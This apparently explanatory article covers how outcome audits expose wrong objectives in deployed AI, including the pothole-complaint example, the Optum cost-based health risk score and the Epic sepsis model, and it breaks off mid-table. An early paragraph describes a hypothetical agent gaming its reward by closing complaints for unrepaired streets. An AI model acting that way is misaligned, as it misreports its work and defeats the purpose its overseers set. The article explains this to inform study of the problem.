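# Finding wrong objectives in deployed AI systems from real outcomes

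## What a wrong objective is and how outcomes expose it

An AI system's objective is the measurable quantity its developers build it to predict or maximise. The people who use the system, or who live with its decisions, usually want something slightly different, such as a patient who gets better or software that works. Often nobody records this intended outcome. An objective is wrong, or misspecified, when it differs from the intended outcome enough to make the system's decisions worse.

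Wrong objectives have come to light in deployed AI systems, including those used in hospitals, tax offices, social media feeds and chatbots. The people who found them were often outsiders, meaning anyone who did not develop the system, such as customers, regulators, researchers, reporters and users. They used outcome audits, comparing the system's scores or actions with outcome data, the records of what later happened to the people, money or code concerned.

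### Counting complaints to find potholes

Suppose a city wants to repair its most dangerous streets. It has a log of residents' complaints but no survey of potholes. So the public works department trains a model to estimate the chance that residents will complain about each street next month, and sends repair crews to the streets with the highest scores.

The intended outcome here is fewer dangerous potholes. The model's objective is to predict complaints accurately. The complaint is the target variable, or label, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome.

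Suppose the city then hands the work to an AI agent, a model that completes a task by taking a sequence of actions with tools. The agent schedules crews, writes to residents and closes complaints. Its developers train it to increase a numerical signal called a reward, which gives it one point for every complaint closed. The agent can therefore earn points by closing complaints about streets that no crew has visited. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The agent and the scoring model use different techniques, but both use complaints as a stand-in for holes in the road.

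Terms vary between authors. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls the intended outcome the "construct" and the fault "target-construct mismatch". *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "target variable" for what the decision-maker cares about and "proxy label" for the recorded quantity. Most machine-learning writing, however, uses "target variable" for whatever the model trains on.

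Organisations may settle for a proxy because the thing they want can't be observed, as Wang and colleagues point out, because nobody has defined it precisely, or because it has too many aspects for a single variable to capture. Sometimes the developer's aims also differ from the public's. For example, the police may want to write as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a 2026 paper on analyses written by language models, cites an ethnographic study in which Passi and Barocas found that data scientists choose targets through judgement and negotiation, not from the technical problem alone.

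*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are measurable but not collected because of practical barriers, such as detailed assessments of health needs. This distinction matters a good deal for auditing a system. Potholes are measurable, since someone can drive round and count them.

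### Accurate and still wrong

More data or a better algorithm may make a complaint model more accurate, but better accuracy does not correct a wrong objective. A model could predict every complaint in the city correctly and still send crews past the worst streets if the people living there do not call.

Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential systems in use, including tools for lending, hiring and pre-trial decisions, and found at least partial evidence of the mismatch in every one. They also argue that some mismatch will nearly always exist, because the construct can rarely be observed directly. The term "wrong objective" is therefore useful only if it is reserved for mismatches that affect decisions. If residents in every part of the city reported nine in ten potholes, for example, the complaint log would be an imperfect but adequate proxy.

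*proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool for checking proxies in online products, notes that estimates based on a proxy can be systematically biased even when the proxy correlates strongly with the real outcome. In two of its production cases, the check led to the rejection of every candidate proxy, and one result was that a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes was never deployed.

### The calibration test

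R is the system's score, Y is the recorded target, H is the intended outcome and G is a group of cases, such as a neighbourhood. E[Y | R, G] is the average of Y among cases in group G that received score R, and E[H | R, G] is the same average for H. A score is calibrated when it agrees with the average outcome among cases given that score.

The test compares these averages between groups at the same score. If E[Y | R, G] is equal across groups but E[H | R, G] is not, the target is suspect, because people with the same score have the same average for what the developer recorded, whatever their group, but not for what people wanted. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues ran this comparison on a hospital risk score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

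Suppose the city's model gave 200 streets the same score, a 0.30 chance of a complaint. Half the streets are in Northside and half in Southside. The city later logs complaints as usual, and an inspector surveys all 200 streets for potholes before any crew goes out.

| Streets with score 0.30 | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Pothole and complaint | 18 | 27 |
| Pothole, no complaint | 2 | 18 |
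| Complaint, no pothole | 12 | 3 |
| Neither | 68 | 52 |
| All streets | 100 | 100 |
| Average of Y (share with a complaint) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average of H (share with a pothole) | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The model predicts complaints exactly right in both neighbourhoods. But when two streets have the same score, and so the same place in the queue, the Southside street is more than twice as likely as the Northside street to have a pothole. The upper rows show that Northside residents reported 18 of their 20 potholes, while Southside residents reported only 27 of their 45, which causes the gap.

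A model with 100% accuracy on its own target would still have this problem. It would pick out the 60 streets with complaints and no others. Crews would make 15 wasted trips and find 45 of the 65 potholes, leaving 2 unrepaired in Northside and 18 in Southside.

A 25-point gap between two groups of 100 is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation, but the same gap between two groups of ten would mean little. If complaints also differed between neighbourhoods at the same score, the evidence would be less clear, because the model might be predicting complaints badly for one of them. The test also depends on a difference between groups. If residents everywhere ignored potholes and complained about noise, the averages could match perfectly while the crews went to the wrong streets. An auditor would then have to check whether high scores go with more potholes at all.

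Auditors seldom have the true outcome, H, so Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, worked out when a substitute will do. Their criterion is sufficiency, which holds when cases with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If sufficiency fails on a measure that depends on H and has no separate link to the group, such as an inspector's count made in the same way everywhere, it also fails on H. The reverse does not follow without further assumptions, because noise in the measure can hide a real gap. Finding no gap is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

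In one simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, with 10,000 synthetic cases, a model trained on a biased proxy met the criterion on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome. The failure was visible on two unbiased measures, though less clearly on the noisier one. The method needs at least one unbiased measure, and the researchers leave open how to identify a biased proxy without one.

### Why ordinary accuracy checks miss the error

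A developer normally tests a model by comparing its predictions with the labels in data held back from training. In the pothole case, those labels are also complaints. The test uses the same target as the training, so the score cannot reveal an error in the choice of target.

Precision, recall and the other usual measures of accuracy count matches or distances between predictions and labels. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy and finds it throughout medical machine learning. Tal objects that developers report the result to doctors simply as "accuracy", which doctors read as closeness to the medical fact. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, judge that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than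 the other kinds of algorithmic bias in the literature.

A developer who trusts the label can even do damage by making the model better at predicting it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines the common advice to give a model all the available data. For example, two streets might each have five past complaints, one in Northside, where residents report nearly everything, and one in Southside, where they report less. The equal count suggests that the Southside street has more potholes. If the city now adds neighbourhood to the model's inputs, the model will correctly predict more future calls from Northside and raise the Northside street's score. This change makes the model better at predicting complaints but worse at predicting potholes.

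The paper proves a general version. Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z the extra one. Suppose that, with X held fixed, Z's correlations with Y and H have opposite signs, and that the model's estimate is linear in Z. Then leaving Z out gives a smaller mean squared error on H. The usual advice holds when the label differs from the truth only by independent noise. Estimating the correlation between Z and H normally requires data that the developer lacks, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that the decision whether to include Z often rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

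Fairness checks that use the recorded target can also miss a wrong objective. Using synthetic health insurance data, Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model that predicted medical spending. At one of the programme's referral thresholds, this made spending equal for Black and White patients with the same score, but widened the gap in their number of chronic conditions.

Developers have informal ways of questioning a target. The data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) looked for cases that a label definition misclassified, and compared a model's behaviour in use with what they expected. One described the checking as "finger in the wind". They considered these checks necessary but insufficient, which seems fair.

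### Obstacles to reading outcomes

If checks against the label cannot find the error, the remedy is to go and look at outcomes. That is harder than the pothole table suggests, because there the inspector surveyed every street before any crew arrived. Guerdan and colleagues sort the difficulties into five sources of what they call target variable bias:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the proxy and the outcome people care about.
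- Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcome.
- Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for the cases that someone chose to act on.
- Selection bias arises when the features of a case influenced those past decisions, so that the data over-represent some groups.
- Confounding arises when something missing from the model's data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

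Measurement error can affect any prediction task. The other four appear only where the decision can affect the outcome. This is true of most real uses but not of many laboratory experiments, such as those that ask people and models to estimate the nutrients in food. Guerdan and colleagues limit their framework to prediction models, excluding generative models and reinforcement learning, which trains agents on reward. But measurement error, at least, also applies to reinforcement learning, since a reward for closed complaints leaves out unreported potholes just as a label based on complaints does.

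#### Selective labels

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the standard example, a pre-trial risk score that predicts whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Only released defendants can fail to appear, so the records don't show whether detained defendants would have appeared. The same problem arises in lending and in hiring, where a company sees the performance only of the people it hired.

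*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) shows how badly the visible cases can mislead. The researchers trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. All the training patients had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and the label was whether they then received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted major cardiac events within 30 days of 65,854 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. There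 the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

This results from how doctors choose whom to test. They send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have disease, and a model trained on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning. The problem was clearest in a separate model trained on unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the ECG normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

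The two groups of patients had different outcome measures, and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of missed disease. But all three original models also did worse than chance at predicting death, which is hard to explain by the choice of measure. The most useful result for auditors may be a small one from the study's simulations, where reweighting the tested cases by the model's inputs alone did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting by the true chance of being tested, using information the model was not given, did. An auditor therefore needs to know how cases came to have recorded outcomes.

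Without that knowledge, the data may support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker saw information that was not recorded. It reaches exact answers only by assuming that the recorded data fully account for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected and some chance of not being selected. An institution that is willing to check some cases at random does not need these assumptions.

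#### Decisions that change the outcome

After a crew fills a pothole, a survey finds a smooth street, so the high score that sent the crew there looks like a mistake. Tal describes a medical case with the same structure. In the mid-1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The network did well, with an AUROC of 0.86. A second program used the same data to produce readable rules, and one was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatics did die less often in those hospitals, because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved them. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit would have sent home asthmatics who needed hospital care to survive.

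Doctors wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, but the patients in the records had received different care. The records counted deaths correctly, and death was the outcome doctors wanted to predict. Tal calls this problem target specification bias and distinguishes it from proxy bias, where the label measures a different kind of thing from the one wanted, such as complaints instead of potholes. A better label can fix proxy bias but cannot fully fix the asthma problem. Tal expects that problem to grow more pronounced as data improve, because the protective effect of intensive care is real and better data capture it more clearly.

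A decision can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail amount because a score predicted reoffending can itself increase reoffending. The calibration test should therefore use values of H from before the system's decision took effect, or from cases that received the same treatment. Otherwise, a gap in H between groups may reflect differences in who got help.

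#### Delay and flawed outcome measures

Some outcomes take years to observe. A lender evaluating a prediction of loan repayment has to wait to see whether the borrower defaults, and may well have replaced the model by then. A quicker measure is tempting, but it is another proxy. In a thought experiment by Wang and colleagues, a fictional state licenses teenage drivers by predicted accident risk, and the developers train the model on speeding violations because accidents are too rare. An auditor with too few accidents to study might also use speeding violations, and find nothing wrong because the model was trained to predict them.

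The independent measure can also be faulty. If the pothole inspector drives through Southside at night and misses half the holes, the two neighbourhoods look alike. In medicine, the outcome may be impossible to determine. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, found that there may be no principled way to choose among methods for filling in unknown labels. Evaluators can partly guard against such faults by repeating the analysis under different plausible assumptions about how the measure relates to the outcome. Testing the system against several outcomes also helps, because *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that a verdict based on one proxy depends heavily on the choice of proxy.

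### What an outsider needs

Whether someone outside the developer can run an outcome audit depends on four things, and the outsiders in the documented cases did not all have the same ones.

One requirement for identifying a wrong objective is knowing what the objective is. An outsider who has the city's scores and a pothole survey, but does not know that the model predicts complaints, can see that Southside streets are worse at the same score but cannot tell whether the target or the model is at fault. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without an algorithm's training data, objective function and prediction method, researchers "can only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity.

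The outsider also needs case-by-case records of the system's scores or actions that can be matched to what happened later. A published average cannot be matched to individual outcomes. The outsider also needs independent data on H, or on a sound substitute for it, that do not come from the target variable and that the system's own decisions have not distorted. Someone other than the developer, such as a hospital or a court, often holds these data.

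The last condition is freedom to publish. A customer may have everything the test requires but be bound by contract to keep the result private. Wang and colleagues note that institutions shut down many decision-making systems after researchers or journalists made their actual performance public.

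## Health care spending used as a measure of health need

Many American hospitals run high-risk care management programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. The programmes aim to prevent emergencies by providing dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software that scores every patient and helps them choose whom to enrol. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one of the most widely used scores predicted how much patients would cost, and so ranked Black patients below White patients who were less ill.

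Their paper did not name the product, but press reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer cited the company's estimate that the algorithm screens 70 million people a year.

### How the score affected who got help

The hospital in the study ran the algorithm three times a year. It automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it gave their primary care doctors extra information from the records and asked whether the programme would help. It did not consider patients below the 55th percentile.

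Ideally, the programme would take the patients who would benefit most from it. Hospitals can't identify them from records, because that would require comparing a patient's health in the programme with the same patient's health outside it. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developer used cost instead. The software used a year of insurance claims, which covered each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

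Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether cost was a good proxy for need. They did not try to settle the separate question of whether the neediest patients gain the most.

### Same score, same cost, different health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all of them insured. The hospital treated them under risk-based contracts, which make a hospital bear some of the financial risk of its patients' treatment. The researchers followed the patients from 2013 to 2015, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. A patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year.

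An auditor who looked only at which patients were selected would have found nothing wrong, and might have thought the software favoured Black patients. They accounted for 11.9% of the patient-years but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients'.

The researchers instead applied the calibration test and found that Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs, the target the algorithm's developer had chosen. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

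Health, however, differed between Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

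The health records miss some illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood test. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, even though they were sicker. The records therefore probably miss more illness among Black patients, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The programme could also have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

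The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a White patient. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

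Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine the cause of the spending gap from their own data, but they cite earlier research on two likely causes. Poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, work and child care. Black patients may also trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted noticeably more preventive care when their doctor was also Black. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap.

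### Simulating a ranking without the gap

To estimate how many places the health gap affected, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

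This became the study's best-known result, but it is better read as a measure of the size of the gap than as a forecast of what a new algorithm would do. The swaps relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. They also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the threshold stayed there. Finally, the figure describes automatic selection, whereas final enrolment also depended on doctors and administrative rules.

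### Retraining on other labels

The retraining experiments are more useful for a forecast. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, again without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

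The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The models differed much less on the other measures, and the researchers judged that all three predicted every outcome reasonably well. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have seen little sign of how much the choice of label mattered to Black patients.

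Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that the cost label also underrated many sick White patients. They used 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that the 2019 team had generated from the original records. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients by the medical features that best predicted illness, without using race.

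Across all patients, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the actual 1.36. But in a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of all patients, it predicted 0.78 conditions too few. In the four healthier groups, it predicted too many. In a second grouping, the score predicted 4.3 conditions for the 3% of patients with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, who actually averaged 7.7.

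The high-blood-pressure group contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. This difference explains part of the racial gap, because the score underrated that group regardless of race. But there was also a racial gap within the group.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models that were identical except for the label. The model trained on cost made errors in the same places as the commercial score, while the model trained on health had no detectable error in any group. The exact size of the errors is uncertain because the data are synthetic and the researchers used their own method to convert the score, but the contrast between the two labels is clear.

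### Was cost a reasonable target?

Optum responded that the algorithm had done its job. The company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), a trade-press report copied on the blog Awesome Capital. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC Health Insights, agreed in the same report. She blamed people's decisions about how to use the tool, because a hospital that targets high-cost patients will miss everyone who never got care.

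Saving money was one of the programme's purposes, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the patients who cost the most might also offer the largest savings. Predicting cost was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The researchers reply that care management reduces spending mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs.

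If care management saves money in the way the researchers describe, total cost was a poor target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. In their retraining results, the total-cost model's top group accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while the avoidable-cost model's top group accounted for 21.5% and included more Black patients. The top group of the model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 18.2%, so a hospital that switched to it from the total-cost model would have lost little on this measure.

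In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum also called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" because hospitals should combine the cost model with other information, above all doctors' knowledge of their patients.

The doctors may have corrected a little of the bias when they chose which patients to enrol, but they left most of it in place. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

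The study did not measure how the bias affected patients' health, as co-author Brian Powers acknowledged in an article from HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. Powers argued that it was still reasonable to infer harm, because there is moderate-quality evidence that these programmes improve patients' self-reported health and sometimes prevent hospital admissions. That seems right, though the size of the harm is unknown.

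### Access through a customer

The researchers got everything they needed for the audit through a hospital that was one of the algorithm's customers. The hospital had the scores because it used them to run its programme. The researchers could link these scores to the insurance claims that the algorithm used as inputs and to medical records of patients' later health. They also knew that the algorithm's target variable was total cost.

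No confidentiality agreement limited what the researchers could report. They had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete, and none of them took money from it. The only outside oversight came from an ethics board at a non-profit academic health centre. They couldn't release the medical records because of patient privacy, so they published synthetic data and their code instead.

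Hospitals later audited sepsis alerts from a similar position, as customers. But customers may not audit the tools they buy. In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, Obermeyer described the people who bought and used the algorithm as deeply committed to equity, yet they were still using a biased tool.

Some years before the study came out, Partners HealthCare in Boston mapped its patients with high scores. Many of them lived in wealthier neighbourhoods, according to Awesome Capital. Christine Vogeli, a co-author of the study who directed evaluation and research for population health at Partners, said this made the team "uncomfortable with just using the tool".

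Partners kept the score but also considered patients' chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits, and left the final decision to primary care doctors. Vogeli said the score alone accounted for only about 15% of the patients the group flagged as candidates. In 2019 the group switched to a tool that uses only chronic conditions. The map was quick to make and needed no health outcomes, but it could not show that the cost label was responsible, because rich neighbourhoods might have had older or sicker residents. Identifying the cause required comparing costs and health at the same score.

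### The manufacturer's replication

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

This is stronger evidence than a second academic study would have been, because the manufacturer had a strong commercial reason to find a mistake in the researchers' work. Its data also covered the whole country, while the original data came from a single hospital, whose patients and doctors might have been unusual.

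The researchers and the company then replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. The company could therefore remove most of the bias with data it already had.

This was an experiment, however, and the sources don't make clear whether customers ever received the new version. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration that aimed to build the improvements into a future version. As of November 2019, Optum had not said whether it would adopt them. Some later accounts could be misread as saying that the product had changed. For example, NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* (2021), a summary of a talk by Obermeyer, reports that the algorithm was 84% less biased after retraining.

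A 2024 version of Optum's product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, still markets the software as a way to find the people who will benefit most from health management programmes. It also advertises forecasts of "expenditure costs and medical service needs". It does not mention a new label or state which target variable the software uses to rank patients.

### Regulators and hospitals after 2019

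On 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. They also noted that state law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, and their letter began an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Neither department appears to have published a result.

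Later efforts by regulators were broader. In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the heads of 30 hospitals for a list of the commercial software they used, according to the Lake County Record-Bee's *California attorney general investigates hospital algorithms for racial bias* (2022). In July 2024 New York's financial services department told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes that guidance as applying to underwriting and pricing, so it would not have covered a hospital choosing patients for extra care.

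The researchers did much of the follow-up work themselves. In November 2019 the University of Chicago's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence, where Mullainathan was faculty director, started an Algorithmic Bias Initiative to help health organisations check their software. The initiative's director, Emily Bembeneck, said in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* that it hardly needed to advertise because "people came to us". In its free guide, the initiative tells organisations to list their algorithms, test each for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones and set up ways to prevent the problem from recurring.

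Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that most organisations had no inventory of the algorithms they were using and nobody in charge of them. When the researchers recommended making an inventory and measuring how well each algorithm performed, every organisation they spoke to replied that it sounded like a lot of work.

Obermeyer and his colleagues also tested care management algorithms at several private and government insurers, and found that every one that predicted cost was biased. The 2019 study had examined only one product, so this finding is important evidence that the problem was the use of cost as the label. Obermeyer did not name the insurers or give figures, so other researchers cannot check the result. At least one competing vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, tested its own cost-prediction models for racial bias using data on Medicare patients, and published the test in September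 2020 (Milliman, 2020).

### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

At least one very large American health algorithm still predicts spending, although it sets payments and does not select patients for care. Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private insurers to run Medicare Advantage plans. It adjusts the payments with a formula that predicts each member's spending from demographic details and diagnoses. These plans account for more than $450 billion of spending a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025).

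Cost is easier to defend as a target here because the formula has to estimate what a plan will spend on its members. But its estimates are based on past spending, which was lower for people who had trouble getting care. If the formula predicts low spending for them again, their plans receive less money to treat them. A Stanford HAI brief warns that this can perpetuate disparities and introduces two alternative algorithms intended to distribute the money more fairly.

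There is less public evidence about the software that chooses patients for extra care. Optum's 2024 page shows that the company was still selling Impact Pro for this purpose and that the software still forecast costs, but it does not show how the software ranked patients then or in 2026.

Other labels are in use. Maryland's primary care programme uses risk models that the state health department documents in the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026). One model predicts avoidable hospital admissions, defined by a federal list of conditions that good outpatient care can often keep from becoming emergencies. This label is close to the avoidable-cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues tested, but it counts admissions instead of dollars. It can still miss sick people who do not go to hospital.

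## Sepsis warnings trained on doctors' own actions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early symptoms are vague and no single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Many hospitals therefore use software that warns staff about patients who are likely to develop it.

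The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used sepsis warnings. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. Epic trained the first version on records that marked sepsis as starting when a doctor acted on it. Hospitals wanted a warning before doctors acted, but researchers at one of them later showed that the score was no better than guessing before that point.

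### A label based on treatment

The first version calculated a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 or 20 minutes, from a patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic built it from more than 400,000 hospital stays and emergency visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

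Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained how Epic labeled sepsis cases in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as cases if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. It set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh told Stat News that the model was "trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (reported in Tech Brew, 2021).

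A label based on sepsis bills leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who would gain the most from a warning. It also makes treatment a good predictor, because patients who have just received antibiotics are more likely to be billed for sepsis. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so it could give high scores to the right patients without adding to what their doctors already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the inputs contain traces of the answer that would be missing when a prediction could help.

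An early clue came from five Colorado hospitals that ran the model in 2017. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the hospitals' existing warning score over 8,206 stays. The researchers, one of whom worked for Epic, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well each score ranked patients. The Epic model did better, with 0.73 against 0.62. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first blood test for lactate, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

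### The first independent test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. They replaced Epic's label with a definition closer to the ones federal health agencies use, and counted only scores from before the patient met that definition. By this definition, 2,552 of the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

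The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of six, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The researchers also counted how often an alert could have helped. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

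Epic replied that the hospital's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, as the company said, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

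Malcom reports that Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Optum had similarly defended its score as an accurate predictor of its target, health spending.

### Moving the cut-off time

Doctors often start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, so a score calculated before the criteria are met may still come after doctors have recognised the illness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier cut-off to address this. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis.

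The researchers calculated the AUROC from the highest score before the cut-off in each hospitalisation, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

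| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
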